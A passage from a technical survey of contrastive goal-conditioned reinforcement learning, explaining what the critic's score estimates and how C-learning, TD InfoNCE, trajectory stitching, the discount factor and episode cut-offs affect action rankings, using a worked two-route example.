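For one combination of s, a and g, this loss contributes p(s, a) · (−2 · d · h + p · h²). Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives h = d/p. The inner product is now the ratio itself, 0.2 for FAST and 1.8 for SLOW, with no free offset. HaoChen and colleagues prove the equivalent result for images, showing that minimizing their loss is the same as minimizing a squared error.

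Reinforcement learning research on successor states also estimates this quantity, up to a constant factor. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, extended Dayan's table of expected visits to continuous environments and approximated it with an inner product of two encoders. Touati and Ollivier (2021) built on this in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, which introduced the forward-backward method. Their inner product estimates the discounted visits to a future state and action, divided by how often that state and action appear in the data. The visits are not multiplied by 1 − γ, so the ratios are larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

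In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) showed that the forward-backward loss is a TD version of a least-squares fit to the ratio. The least-squares loss is the spectral loss up to a factor of 2. TD learning is easy here because the Bellman equation still holds when both sides are divided by p(g).

Dropping the logarithm changes what short vectors can represent. The two-route ratios form a table with two rows, and vectors with two entries reproduce it exactly, including the zeros that the logarithm turns into minus infinity. With one entry per vector, the best least-squares fit gives both actions a score of 1 at every position, so the scores don't distinguish the actions. The log critic with one entry per vector could still rank them correctly for G.

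In other cases, the log ratio is easier to represent than the ratio itself. Suppose the cart aims at a mark m and stops at a point g with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the stopping point is its only future state. With distances in metres, the log density is −50(g − m)² plus a constant. Expanding the square gives a term in g alone, a term in m alone and the product 100gm, so vectors with three entries can represent the log ratio exactly, whatever the goal marginal. The ratio itself contains the factor exp(100gm), which vectors with finitely many entries cannot represent exactly over a range of aims and stopping points.

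Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for forward-backward methods. In a finite world, the vectors need at least as many entries as there are state-action pairs to fit exactly. With fewer entries, the error in the optimal value can, in the worst case, be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Touati and Ollivier found that their shorter vectors preserved long-range behaviour but blurred rewards locally.

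The loss also changes what a negative score means. A negative score is normal from a critic that estimates the log ratio, but it is always an error from one that estimates the ratio itself, because an inner product can be negative and a true ratio can't. Small ratios are a bigger practical problem. Suppose a distant goal has a ratio of 0.001 after one action and 0.009 after another. The log scores differ by 2.20, as they do for FAST and SLOW, but the ratios differ by only 0.008. An error of 0.01 in the least-squares estimate would be tiny for most purposes, but it could reverse the ranking of these two actions.

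The main advantage of ratios is that they can be added across goals. Blier and colleagues note that, for a fixed policy, the value of an action is the sum of its occupancies weighted by the rewards. A ratio critic can therefore evaluate an action for a mixture of goals with a single inner product. The mixture's goal vector is the average of r(g)ψ(g) over the data, where r(g) is the reward at g.

Suppose a user of the two-route agent would be equally happy with W or X. The total occupancy of the two positions is 0.9 after FAST and 0.1 after SLOW. A ratio critic recovers these numbers from the goal vector 0.05ψ(W) + 0.45ψ(X), whose weights are the goal marginals. Adding ψ(W) and ψ(X) without weights gives 2 for both actions, because it counts the rare position W too heavily. Touati and Ollivier face the same issue when they subtract the vectors of forbidden states from a goal's vector, and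 they need a hand-set constant to make up for not knowing how common those states are.

Adding goal vectors has a different effect with a log critic. The sum of two log ratios is the logarithm of their product, so it is high only if the action makes both positions common. FAST never visits W and SLOW never visits X, so both actions score minus infinity for a user who would accept either position. Exponentiating each score, multiplying it by p(g) and then adding the results fixes this, but it requires a separate inner product for each goal and fails if the loss has left an unknown offset c(g).

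Adding up occupancies gives the value of one fixed policy, but the best policy for a mixture of goals may differ from the best policy for any one of them. The forward-backward method therefore gives the mixture's vector to the first encoder as an extra input, so that the policy and its occupancies change together. This makes training circular, because the policy and the occupancies depend on each other. In a problem with three states, Zheng and colleagues found that the method still had an error of 0.04 in the ratio after 100,000 training steps. Their alternative, one-step forward-backward, estimates the ratio only for the data-collecting policy, as contrastive reinforcement learning does, and its errors fell below 10⁻⁷.

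The simpler method also scored higher than the original in eight of ten simulated domains. On single-goal tasks, though, it often scored well below methods that learn a distance to the goal. On one cube-moving task, it scored 3, while the best of those methods scored 30. Zheng and colleagues suspect this is because a reward for one exact goal reduces to a single goal vector.

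## Whose behaviour the score describes

The log ratio contains the occupancy of the data-collecting policy. This has not been a problem in the two-route example so far, because with q = 1 that policy always went from W to G, as an agent aiming for G should. If q = 0.05 instead, only one in twenty visits to W leads to G. The occupancy of G after SLOW falls to 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, while its occupancy after FAST stays at 0.1. The goal marginal p(G) falls to 0.0725, and the ideal scores become −0.48 for SLOW and 0.32 for FAST. The agent picks FAST and overshoots, although taking SLOW and then always heading for G would give an occupancy of 0.9.

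These scores are correct estimates of the recorded behaviour. They rank actions by what the data-collecting policy would do next, and SLOW ranks first only if q is greater than 1/9.

### An average over goals

A low q doesn't require an incompetent policy. Suppose the policy can already go from W to either G or X, whichever the user commands. If 95% of its trips through W were trips to X, then q is 0.05. The critic receives the state, the action and a future state, but not the goal the agent was pursuing, so training pools all the trips. Eysenbach and colleagues write the pooled occupancy in their 2022 paper as an average over commanded goals, which for finitely many goals is

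d(g | s, a) = Σ p(g′ | s, a) · d_g′(g | s, a), summed over the commanded goals g′

Here d_g′ is the occupancy under the policy commanded to reach g′, and p(g′ | s, a) is how often the agent was pursuing g′ when it took action a in state s. For SLOW and G, the sum is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.045. An agent trying to reach G needs only d_G(G | start, SLOW), which is 0.9.

The weights depend on the action as well as the state. If the agent took SLOW only on trips to G, all the weight would fall on those trips and the critic's value for SLOW would be 0.9. The average is therefore most misleading when the agent takes the same action for many different goals and then follows different paths depending on the goal.

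### New rounds of data

An agent that keeps collecting data can correct the ranking. The critic already ranks the actions at W correctly, since heading for G gives an occupancy of 1 and heading for X gives 0. After an actor update, the policy therefore heads for G from W whenever G is the goal, so every new trip along SLOW with G as the goal reaches it. The old recordings remain in storage, which held up to a million transitions in the 2022 experiments, but relatively few new trips can outweigh them. If 50 of 1,000 old trips along SLOW reached G, then 69 new trips that all reach G raise q above one in nine.

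But the same update also makes the policy prefer FAST at the start. If the agent always takes FAST when pursuing G, those 69 trips never happen and the estimate for SLOW stays at 0.045. Visits to W on the way to other goals don't help, because the agent then continues somewhere else. Starting extra attempts at W doesn't help either, because positives for SLOW come only from trajectories in which the agent took SLOW. The agent has to keep trying SLOW occasionally while pursuing G. If it takes SLOW on 5% of its attempts, it needs about 1,400 attempts to make the 69 trips.

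When the critic scores an action too high, the agent takes it and the new recordings correct the score, but the agent avoids actions scored too low, so those errors can persist. An agent learning from a fixed dataset can't correct either kind of error this way.

### The improvement guarantee and its filter

Lemma 4.2 of the 2022 paper is meant to guarantee that a round of contrastive reinforcement learning does not make the policy much worse. It assumes finitely many states and actions and an ideal critic. It also adds a filter to the algorithm. For each stretch of trajectory τ between a state-action pair and its positive example, the filter compares how likely the policy was to produce τ under the commanded goal and under the goal it actually reached. It discards the example if

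| π(τ | commanded goal) / π(τ | reached goal) − 1 | > ε

The filter thus keeps an example only if the agent would have acted in much the same way had it been aiming for the state it reached. For every goal that the user might command, the lemma then states that

value of the new policy ≥ value of the old policy − 2γε / (1 − γ)

The proof has two steps. In the first, the filter is supposed to keep a goal's value under the policy pursuing it within ε of its value under policies pursuing other goals. The second step uses the standard result that if every value is off by at most ε, the action that looks best is at most 2ε worse than the old policy's choice. Summing this loss over later time steps, with weights γ, γ² and so on, gives a bound of 2γε/(1 − γ).

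With γ = 0.99, as in the 2022 experiments, the permitted loss is 198ε. An occupancy can't exceed 1 when there are finitely many states, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.005. Such a strict filter would discard most long stretches of trajectory, because small differences compound. If each action is 1% more likely under one goal than the other, the ratio reaches 1.64 after 50 steps.

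There is a more serious problem with the first step, which the two-route example shows. Suppose the policy tosses a coin between FAST and SLOW whatever the goal, and then heads from W to the commanded goal. The user commands G in 5% of episodes and X in the rest. Every recorded stretch is exactly as likely under the goal it reached as under the commanded goal, so the filter discards nothing, even with ε = 0. The critic values FAST at 0.1 and SLOW at 0.045, and the new policy always takes FAST when commanded to reach G. Its value for G drops from 0.5 to 0.1, although the lemma allows no drop at all. (The same happens when goals are full states, if FAST lands on G for good one time in ten and on X otherwise.)

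The filter can remove trajectories that reached G by accident, but it can't add the ones that would have reached G if the agent had been aiming for it. The bound holds if the ratio is within ε of 1 for every trajectory the policies could produce, but then the policies for different goals must behave almost identically.

Eysenbach and colleagues left the filter out of their main experiments. When they tested its effect, they found that filtering can hurt performance. The paper's successful results therefore come from an algorithm that the lemma doesn't cover.

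### C-learning: evaluating the current policy

The goal average disappears if the critic evaluates the policy that is pursuing g, whoever collected the data. The TD form of C-learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this with single recorded transitions. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a recorded state s, action a and next state s′, and draw a random state g from the stored data.
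2. Choose a next action a′ with the current policy, commanded to reach g. The action that the agent actually took at s′ plays no part.
3. Compute the weight w = exp f(s′, a′, g) from the critic's current scores.
4. Train the critic's score for (s, a) on three examples: s′ as a positive with weight 1 − γ, g as a positive with weight γw, and g as a negative with weight 1.

The same random state is used as both a positive and a negative. As a positive, it stands in for a future state that the data don't contain. A future state of (s, a) is the next state with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a future state of (s′, a′). The data contain the next state but not futures of the current policy. If the critic is right, w equals d(g | s′, a′) / p(g), so random states weighted by w have the same distribution as those missing futures. This technique is called importance weighting. Training treats w as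 a fixed number when it adjusts the critic.

Solving for the ideal odds, as in the original derivation, gives

exp f(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) · p(next state = g | s, a) / p(g) + γ · E[ exp f(s′, a′, g) ]

This is the Bellman equation for occupancy with both sides divided by p(g). In the two-route example, suppose the current policy heads from W to G when G is the commanded goal. With p(G) still at 0.0725, the weight at W is 1/0.0725, or 13.8. SLOW never lands on G at the next step, so its ratio is 0.9 × 13.8 = 12.4, and multiplying by p(G) gives an occupancy of 0.9. It doesn't matter that only one visit to W in twenty led to G, because a few such transitions are enough, in principle, to learn where that action leads.

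The ideal critic is now the log of d_g(g | s, a) / p(g), where the policy under evaluation changes with the goal. After SLOW, G has occupancy 0.9 under the policy pursuing G, and X has occupancy 0.9 under the policy pursuing X. These occupancies sum to more than 1 because they describe different policies. The exponentiated scores therefore no longer average 1 over the negatives, and an offset correction that relies on that average would fail here.

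Eysenbach and colleagues prove that C-learning converges to the best policy in a finite world. They also tested its predictions in a continuous gridworld, measuring the mismatch between predicted and true future states by KL divergence. When the data came from the policy being evaluated, the TD and Monte Carlo versions were about equally accurate, and Q-learning with hindsight relabelling had more than three times the error. When the data came from a different policy, the TD version beat the Monte Carlo version and had 14% lower error than Q-learning. In simulated robot tasks, C-learning matched the best earlier methods, and it was substantially better at tasks that required a robot arm to move objects.

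The derivation also explains what share of training goals to draw at random instead of from the next state, which researchers had tuned by hand in earlier relabelling methods. In C-learning, next states have a total weight of 1 − γ and random states have an average weight of 1 + γ, so the random share is (1 + γ)/2. With γ = 0.9, this is 95%. When Eysenbach and colleagues varied the share in Q-learning, the best value almost exactly matched this formula.

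In the 2022 comparison by Eysenbach and colleagues, C-learning, a TD method, beat the simple Monte Carlo method on three tasks and did worse on others. Training on the sum of their losses was consistently among the best approaches. Adding the losses also blends the two estimates, so the combined critic's value for SLOW would be (0.9 + 0.045)/2, or about 0.47, still well above FAST.

### Temporal-difference InfoNCE

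*Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (Zheng et al.) gives the softmax version of this method, which also splits the future into the next state and later states. The loss term with weight 1 − γ trains the critic to pick the recorded next state out of a batch of random states. In the term with weight γ, random states, each with its own importance weight, stand in for the later states.

The weights need more care than in C-learning, because training would pass the softmax's unknown offset c(s′, a′) back to earlier states. Zheng and colleagues remove it with the same correction that Li and colleagues use, dividing by the average exponentiated score:

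w = exp f(s′, a′, g) / [ average of exp f(s′, a′, g_j) over the batch ]

The method computes w from a slowly updated copy of the encoders, which keeps the training targets from shifting too quickly.

For goal-reaching, the critic takes the commanded goal g as an extra input, so its score is f(s, a, g, future state). It estimates the occupancy of any future state under the policy commanded to reach g. For a fixed s, a and g, all the scores describe the same policy, so the division remains valid. The actor picks actions that maximise the softmax probability of the commanded goal rather than the raw score, which cancels the offset in the actor step too.

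Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy in a small gridworld where they could compute the true occupancies. A uniformly random policy collected the data, and the methods estimated the occupancy of that same policy. The new method needed about 6,500 transitions to match the accuracy of Monte Carlo InfoNCE with 10 million, a factor of roughly 1,500. It needed 130 times less data than C-learning and almost 20 times less than the successor representation. These savings come from reusing data, because what the critic learns about the future from one state improves its estimates for every action that leads there. They don't come from correcting for a different policy's behaviour, since the policy that collected the data was also the one being evaluated.

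On simulated tasks with a Fetch robot arm, the method matched or beat all the alternatives, and on the harder tasks its median success rate was twice that of the strongest alternative. It was the only method with more than negligible success at picking and placing or sliding an object using camera images. It also beat standard contrastive reinforcement learning on five of six fixed maze datasets. However, the algorithm is more complicated and has more settings to tune, and its convergence proof is for a slightly different loss, in which exact averages replace the sums over a batch.

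### Joining pieces of different trajectories

Low values of q make a Monte Carlo critic undervalue a route that the data contain. In other datasets, no single trajectory contains the whole route. Suppose half the recordings begin at the start, take SLOW to W and continue to X, and the other half begin at W and go to G. Together they show how to get from the start to G, but G never follows SLOW in any recording, so the Monte Carlo estimate of G's occupancy after SLOW is zero and the ideal score is minus infinity. In a process called stitching, TD learning can use the second group to value W and then pass this value back to SLOW.

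Zheng and colleagues compared TD InfoNCE with Monte Carlo InfoNCE in their gridworld. In one dataset, every trajectory traced a Z shape, and the task was to travel between places that no single trajectory connected. TD InfoNCE found routes by combining trajectories, and Monte Carlo InfoNCE did not. In another dataset, 95% of the paths between two places were long and 5% were short, much like q = 0.05. TD InfoNCE found the short path, and Monte Carlo InfoNCE did not.

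*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, October 2026) states more exactly what Monte Carlo positives estimate in pooled data. They average the occupancies of the separate policies, which can differ from the occupancy of a single mixture policy that chooses actions in each state with the frequencies found in the pooled data. In the example, the mixture policy goes from W to G half the time, so its occupancy of G after SLOW is 0.45. The recorded positives give zero, because the policy that took SLOW never went to G. The 2022 paper by Eysenbach and colleagues equates the two quantities. Lawson and colleagues point out that the two match in how often each state occurs overall, but not necessarily in what follows a particular state and action.

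Lawson and colleagues generate the missing positives with a geometric horizon model, a generative network that takes a state and an action and outputs a sample from the discounted occupancy without simulating the steps in between. They train the model by TD learning because training it on recorded futures would reproduce the gap. With TD learning, a generated future can begin in one recording and continue in another.

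Plain TD training becomes difficult when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.998, only 0.2% of the training weight falls on recorded next states and the rest on the model's own predictions. Lawson and colleagues therefore first jump ahead within a recorded trajectory, by a random number of steps drawn with a smaller discount factor ω. The state they reach is either used as a training target or the model predicts onward from it. With ω = 0.99, recorded states make up about 20% of the targets. But each jump stays within one trajectory, so a larger ω brings back some of the Monte Carlo bias.

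The main experiments use the generated states as extra goals for imitation learning, which raised average success from 31% to 79% on four simulated mazes. Lawson and colleagues also gave the generated states to a contrastive critic as positives, and left the actor's training goals unchanged. These are the success rates on the same four mazes:

| Source of the critic's positives | Average success |
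|---|---|
| Recordings only | 4% |
| Recordings and a model trained on recorded futures | 2% |
| Recordings and a model trained by plain TD | 9% |
| Recordings and a model trained by TD with jumps | 36% |

In the second row, extra generated data without joined trajectories did not help, so the improvement in the last row probably comes from the joining. Success on the largest maze was still only 1%.

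Even with joining, the score is still an average over behaviours. The model approximates the occupancy of the mixture policy, which is 0.45 for SLOW when half the visits to W lead to G. If only one visit in twenty did, the value would be 0.045 again and FAST would score higher. C-learning and goal-conditioned TD InfoNCE avoid this averaging by choosing the next action with the current policy, whereas Lawson and colleagues use the recorded next action.

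### When the demonstrator knew something the learner doesn't

All these remedies assume that the recorded transitions show where an action leads. This assumption fails in the corridor beside the lava, where the demonstrator felt a wind that the data omit. The wind is a confounder, so the critic learns a correlation rather than the effect of the action.

A commanded goal that the critic never receives is also a hidden influence, but a milder one. It affects only which actions the agent chooses, so replacing the later actions, as C-learning does, removes its effect. Wind affects where an action leads. If the recorded transitions include forward moves only in safe wind, no choice of later actions can correct for this.

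Huang and colleagues built the windy corridor as a 15-by-15 grid. The wind blows south 10% of the time, independently at each step. The short route takes about 13 steps but passes six positions where moving forward in a south wind is fatal. The safe route takes about 39 steps. Of 1,000 demonstrations, 952 follow the short route, waiting whenever the wind is dangerous, and all 1,000 reach the goal.

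A learner that can't sense the wind has about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of surviving the short route. If γ = 0.99 and the learner stays at the goal once it arrives, its occupancy of the goal is about 0.47 by the short route and 0.68 by the safe one. But the short route looks certain to succeed in the demonstrations, with an occupancy close to 0.89, so the critic ranks it first.

The experimental results matched this almost exactly. Standard contrastive reinforcement learning reached the goal in 51.3% of test episodes in each of five training runs. Two methods based on TD learning also scored 51.3% in every run.

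Huang and colleagues' method, CauCRL, compares the learner's action with what the demonstrator would have done in the same situation. The recordings show what happens when both would move forward, but not when the learner would move forward and the demonstrator would wait, so CauCRL assumes a bad outcome in the second case. At an exposed position the demonstrator waits 10% of the time, so CauCRL's model gives a bad outcome to about 10% of the learner's forward moves there. The pessimism is accurate in this task because the demonstrator waits exactly when moving would be fatal. In general it gives a lower bound on the true occupancy, provided the model finds the worst case that fits the data. CauCRL then simulates the learner's own policy in this model and takes the critic's positives from the simulated futures.

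| Task | Standard contrastive RL | CauCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Windy corridor | 51.3% | 91.9% |
| Point maze with hidden swamps | 34.7% | 100% |
| Ant maze with falling rocks | 62.9% | 81.5% |

In the corridor, CauCRL took the safe route in every test episode. In the point maze, the short route crosses three swamp cells, each active 30% of the time, so a learner that can't see them has a 34% (0.7³) chance of getting through. This is again close to the standard method's score.

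The comparison isn't entirely even, because CauCRL trains on additional data. In the corridor, this data consists of states from 1,000 random trajectories. In the ant maze, it consists of 300 recordings in which the experimenters overrode the demonstrator's decision to wait and rocks hit the robot. Those recordings contain the failures that the demonstrations lack, so some of the improvement in the ant maze may come from the data rather than the method.

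### Collecting data for one hard goal

An agent that collects its own data can avoid the average over goals more simply, by pursuing only one goal. Earlier experiments had usually commanded a range of goals during data collection, including easy ones, so that the agent could progress to harder ones. In *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) commanded the final, hard goal in every episode and left the rest of contrastive reinforcement learning unchanged.

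When g* is the only commanded goal, the weights p(g′ | s, a) all fall on g*. The critic's estimate for g* then describes attempts to reach g*, including those by earlier versions of the policy. For any other goal, the estimate describes how often the agent visits it on the way to g*.

This explains why the estimate should be good once the agent can reach g*, but not how the agent first gets there. Before the first success, g* appears among neither the positives nor the negatives, so the ratio d/p is zero divided by zero. The critic's score for g* then depends entirely on how the networks generalise from other states. Liu and colleagues expected the method to fail for this reason, and because it does not explicitly reward exploration.

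The single-goal agent learned all four tasks it was tested on. In three of them, a robot arm had to move a block between bins, put a lid on a box or insert a peg into a hole. The fourth was a spiral maze. An agent is very unlikely to reach these goals by chance. A random policy had no successes in 600,000 episodes on each of the arm tasks, or in 400,000 in the maze. The single-goal agent first put the lid on the box after 3,197 attempts. In all four tasks it ended with a considerably higher success rate than an agent whose commanded goals ranged from easy to hard. On the block task, it learned to move its hand, then to push the block and then to pick it up, before it had completed the task once.

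The actor chooses actions that the critic scores highly for g*. Those actions lead to new states, and training on these states changes the critic's scores. Liu and colleagues say they have no clear theoretical explanation for why this leads the agent towards the goal so effectively, but their experiments indicate that the critic's inner-product form matters. Performance was also worse when the actor was trained on g* alone than when it was trained on other goals too, even though the agent pursued only g* when collecting data.

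## The discount factor and how future states are sampled

The discount factor γ sets how far ahead positive examples are sampled during training, so the meaning of the score depends on it. Training on the same recordings with a different γ gives different scores and can change which action ranks first.

The number of steps between a state-action pair and its positive example averages 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the horizon. The horizon is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Positives can also come from beyond the horizon; with γ = 0.99, half come from the next 69 steps and about 37% from more than 100 steps ahead.

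Some choice of this kind is unavoidable because, as *C-Planning* (2021) points out, any goal-reaching method has to assume something about when the agent should reach the goal.

### Arriving early or staying

In the two-route example with q = 1, FAST puts the agent on G at the first step only, so its occupancy of G is 1 − γ. SLOW puts the agent on G at every step after the first, so its occupancy is γ.

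| γ | Horizon (steps) | FAST | SLOW | Score of SLOW minus score of FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.60 |

The preferred action changes at γ = 0.5, and both rankings are correct. At γ = 0.3, being at G on the next step counts for more than being at G on all later steps combined.

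Eysenbach and colleagues describe the objective as going to the goal and staying there, which suits a robot that has to hold a position. It suits a runner crossing a finish line less well, because the runner would want FAST, which ranks first only when γ is below 0.5. At such values, the occupancy of distant goals is close to zero. With γ = 0.3, passing through a goal 50 steps away gives an occupancy below 10⁻²⁵. Since γ sets both the critic's time horizon and the value of staying at the goal, a user can't adjust them separately.

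γ also changes how much the data-collecting policy matters. If only a fraction q of visits to W lead to G, the occupancy of G after SLOW is γq, and SLOW ranks first when q is greater than (1 − γ)/γ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers this threshold from 1/9 to 1/99. With q = 0.05, the agent takes SLOW at any γ above about 0.952. A larger γ helps here only because FAST leaves G immediately. If FAST instead landed on G for good one time in ten, its occupancy would be 0.1 at every γ, and SLOW could never beat it with q = 0.05.

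### Occupancy, the chance of arriving and the time taken

If an agent arrives at its goal at step k and stays, its occupancy of the goal is γ^(k−1). If the arrival time is random, the occupancy is the average of γ^(k−1), counting attempts that never arrive as zero. This average differs from both the chance of ever arriving and the expected arrival time.

*Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Akella, 2023) gives a small problem in which these quantities differ. A risky action reaches the goal in one step with probability p and otherwise traps the agent permanently. A safe action always reaches the goal in two steps. We assume that the agent stays at the goal once it arrives.

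- The chance of ever arriving is p for the risky action and 1 for the safe one. The safe action wins for any p below 1, and it would still win if it took a million steps.
- The expected arrival time is infinite for the risky action, because some attempts never arrive. The safe action wins again.
- The occupancy is p for the risky action and γ for the safe one, so the risky action wins if p is greater than γ.

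Some earlier methods trained a network to predict the number of steps between two recorded states and used the prediction as a distance. Akella shows that this fails badly here, because attempts that end in the trap never reach the goal and so contribute no step counts for it. The predicted distance is 1 for the risky action and 2 for the safe one, whatever p is, so an agent minimising the distance takes the risky action even when it fails 90% of the time. Contrastive training avoids this mistake because failed attempts still supply the trap as a positive, which lowers the goal's share of the positives.

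Occupancy therefore trades delay against risk, at a rate set by γ. Each extra step of delay multiplies the occupancy by γ, which has the same effect as an extra 1 − γ chance of never arriving. A ten-step delay lowers occupancy as much as a 9.6% chance of never arriving when γ = 0.99, and as much as a 1% chance when γ = 0.999. The usual setting of 0.99 implies that a robot should accept a 9% chance of getting stuck to save ten steps, which a designer who cares about safety may not want.

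Akella also relates occupancy to expected arrival time. Writing Δ for the number of steps until arrival, Jensen's inequality gives

log E[γ^Δ] ≥ E[Δ] · log γ

The two sides are equal when the arrival time is fixed, so in a deterministic world maximising occupancy is the same as finding the shortest path, provided the agent can stay at the goal. A route whose arrival time varies has a higher occupancy than a fixed-time route with the same average. With γ = 0.9, a route that always takes 11 steps has an occupancy of 0.35, while one that is equally likely to take 1 step or 21 has an occupancy of 0.56.

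A critic can keep the timing information by having a separate output for each number of steps. Akella's method, distributional NCE, trains each output to classify whether the goal is the state exactly that many steps ahead. Leaving out the common factor 1/p(G), the ideal odds for G in the two-route example are 1, 0, 0, … after FAST and 0, 1, 1, … after SLOW. Summing these with weights (1 − γ)γ^(k−1) gives back 1 − γ and γ. The discount factor enters only in this sum, so in principle a user could change it without retraining the critic. However, the number of outputs is finite, so the last one has to cover all later steps together. Distributional NCE beat both standard contrastive reinforcement learning and C-learning on all but the easiest tasks.

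Experiments with robots show that an agent can learn to reach a target without learning to stay there. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to minimise a discounted measure of the time until it first reached a target. With 32-layer networks, it reached the target in every episode but spent almost no time there, because it lunged at full speed and fell on arrival. A robot arm trained the same way got a cube to its target in about 90% of episodes, but hit the cube so hard that the cube slid past. When training required the humanoid to stay in the target region for 32 consecutive steps, it slowed down as it approached and spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps there.

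Occupancy already rewards staying, so a contrastive critic shouldn't need this fix, at least if the recordings continue after a fall. But it gives the agent only a weak incentive to arrive sooner. At γ = 0.99, arriving ten steps sooner raises the ideal score by only 0.10, and Akella found that maximising the likelihood of reaching the goal gave agents little reason to reach it sooner. In *ChronoSRL*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) train the policy on a weighted sum of two values, one for arriving and one for time spent near the goal. They describe the second as the occupancy that contrastive reinforcement learning estimates, up to normalisation. Both values rank actions in the same order if the agent always stays after arriving, but they differ when it passes through the goal or falls. They therefore give the occupancy value more weight when more of the recorded episodes end early. Their method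 learned faster than the contrastive baseline on all seven locomotion and navigation tasks they tried.

If an episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, time spent there no longer adds to the value. A reward of 1 at the goal is then worth γ^d from d steps away. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inverts this formula to estimate d.

### Why distant goals are hard to tell apart

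Suppose one action gets an agent to its goal ten steps sooner than another, and the agent stays there in both cases. At γ = 0.99, the ideal scores differ by 0.10 however far away the goal is. But detecting this difference takes far more data when the goal is distant.

The goal makes up 91% of the positives if the agent reaches it at step 10 and 83% if the agent reaches it at step 20. For arrivals at steps 500 and 510, the shares are 0.66% and 0.60%. The table shows how many positives each action needs before the expected difference reaches two standard errors, assuming independent draws and a critic that counts them.

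| γ | Arriving at step 10 or 20 | Arriving at step 500 or 510 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 120 | about 125,000 |
| 0.999 | about 1,100 | about 52,000 |

Raising γ to 0.999 cuts the number of samples needed for the distant goal by more than half but increases the number for the near goal almost tenfold. It also moves the ideal scores closer together, because ten steps now change them by only 0.01. A real network may need far fewer samples than a counter because it shares information between similar states, but the same trade-off applies.

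There are few measurements of the effect of γ, and none shows that a larger value solves the problem. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* tested standard contrastive reinforcement learning on long tasks with γ set to 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999. Success was low in every case, and raising γ did not make the standard method match the paper's waypoint-planning method, which kept γ at 0.99. The paper suggests that a larger γ makes near and distant goals harder to distinguish, which fits the table above. The standard method in this comparison scored pairs by the distance between their vectors rather than their inner product, so the result may not hold exactly for inner products.

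The best γ also seems to depend on the task. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) uses a contrastive model to reward an agent for exploring, and tests different values of the γ used to sample the model's positives. γ = 0.99 generally worked well and was best for a robot arm picking objects from a bin. Smaller values worked better for a humanoid in a U-shaped maze. For a four-legged robot in a harder maze, 0.91 gave faster exploration early on, but the difference disappeared by the end of training. These results measure exploration, so they are only indirect evidence about goal-reaching.

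More data can make distant goals learnable, though not reliably. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports results for a humanoid in a giant maze, trained on a billion recorded steps. Contrastive reinforcement learning averaged 62% success, but with a spread of ±42 points, which suggests that some training runs failed almost completely. Another Monte Carlo method averaged 79% with a spread of only 4 points, so learning from whole recorded futures can't be the only source of the instability.

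Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues made a maze four times larger without enlarging the goal region. The contrastive method's success rate fell below 30%, while their method, which predicts arrival times, stayed above 80%. They think this drop happened because the contrastive loss spreads vectors evenly through the space and so pushes similar states apart. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the two methods also differ in several other ways.

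### Recordings cut off by a time limit

Raising γ has less effect than the horizon formula suggests, because recorded episodes end. Simulated episodes often stop after a fixed number of steps, such as 1,000. Training can only draw positives from the steps left in the episode, so standard code rescales the weights of those steps to add up to 1.

At the start of a 1,000-step episode, γ = 0.999 gives an average look-ahead of 418 steps, well below the nominal 1,000. Halfway through, the average is 230 steps, compared with 97 for γ = 0.99, so a tenfold increase in the nominal horizon increases the average look-ahead only 2.4 times. As γ approaches 1, sampling becomes uniform over the remaining steps, and further increases change almost nothing. This may partly explain why larger values did not help in the long tasks.

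Cut-offs can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that every recording in the two-route example stops after two steps. With γ = 0.9, the weights of 0.1 and 0.09 become 0.53 and 0.47 after rescaling. FAST is at G on the first step and SLOW on the second, so FAST ranks first. This ranking is wrong because the recordings omit the later steps, when the agent would have remained at G after SLOW. Rescaling doesn't change the order, since it multiplies both actions' occupancies by the same number. With one more recorded step, SLOW correctly ranks first, at 0.63 to 0.37 for FAST.

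Lawson and colleagues use TD learning partly because it can estimate some of what comes after a cut-off.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, is another remedy. It treats a cut-off attempt as censored, meaning that the agent had not reached the goal when observation stopped. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts to reach a goal. On the first step, two succeed, four hit the time limit and four continue. On the second step, two of the remaining four succeed. The estimated chance of success, given no earlier success, is 0.2 on the first step and 0.5 on the second. The chance of failing at both steps is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the estimated chance of arriving within two steps is 60%. Counting the cut-off attempts as failures would give 40%, and discarding them would give 67%.

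Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues train a network to predict these step-by-step chances for any state, action and goal. An attempt that arrives at step t raises the predicted chance at t and lowers the earlier ones, while a censored attempt only lowers the chances up to the point where it stopped. This corrects the estimate of arrival times if the cut-offs are unrelated to how well the attempts were going, which can be true of a time limit but not of attempts that end in a fall.

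### Episodes that end in failure

After a fall or a crash, the agent will never be at the goal, so the correct value for the missing steps is zero. But standard contrastive reinforcement learning treats a failure much like a time limit. It draws positives only from the states before the failure and rescales their weights.

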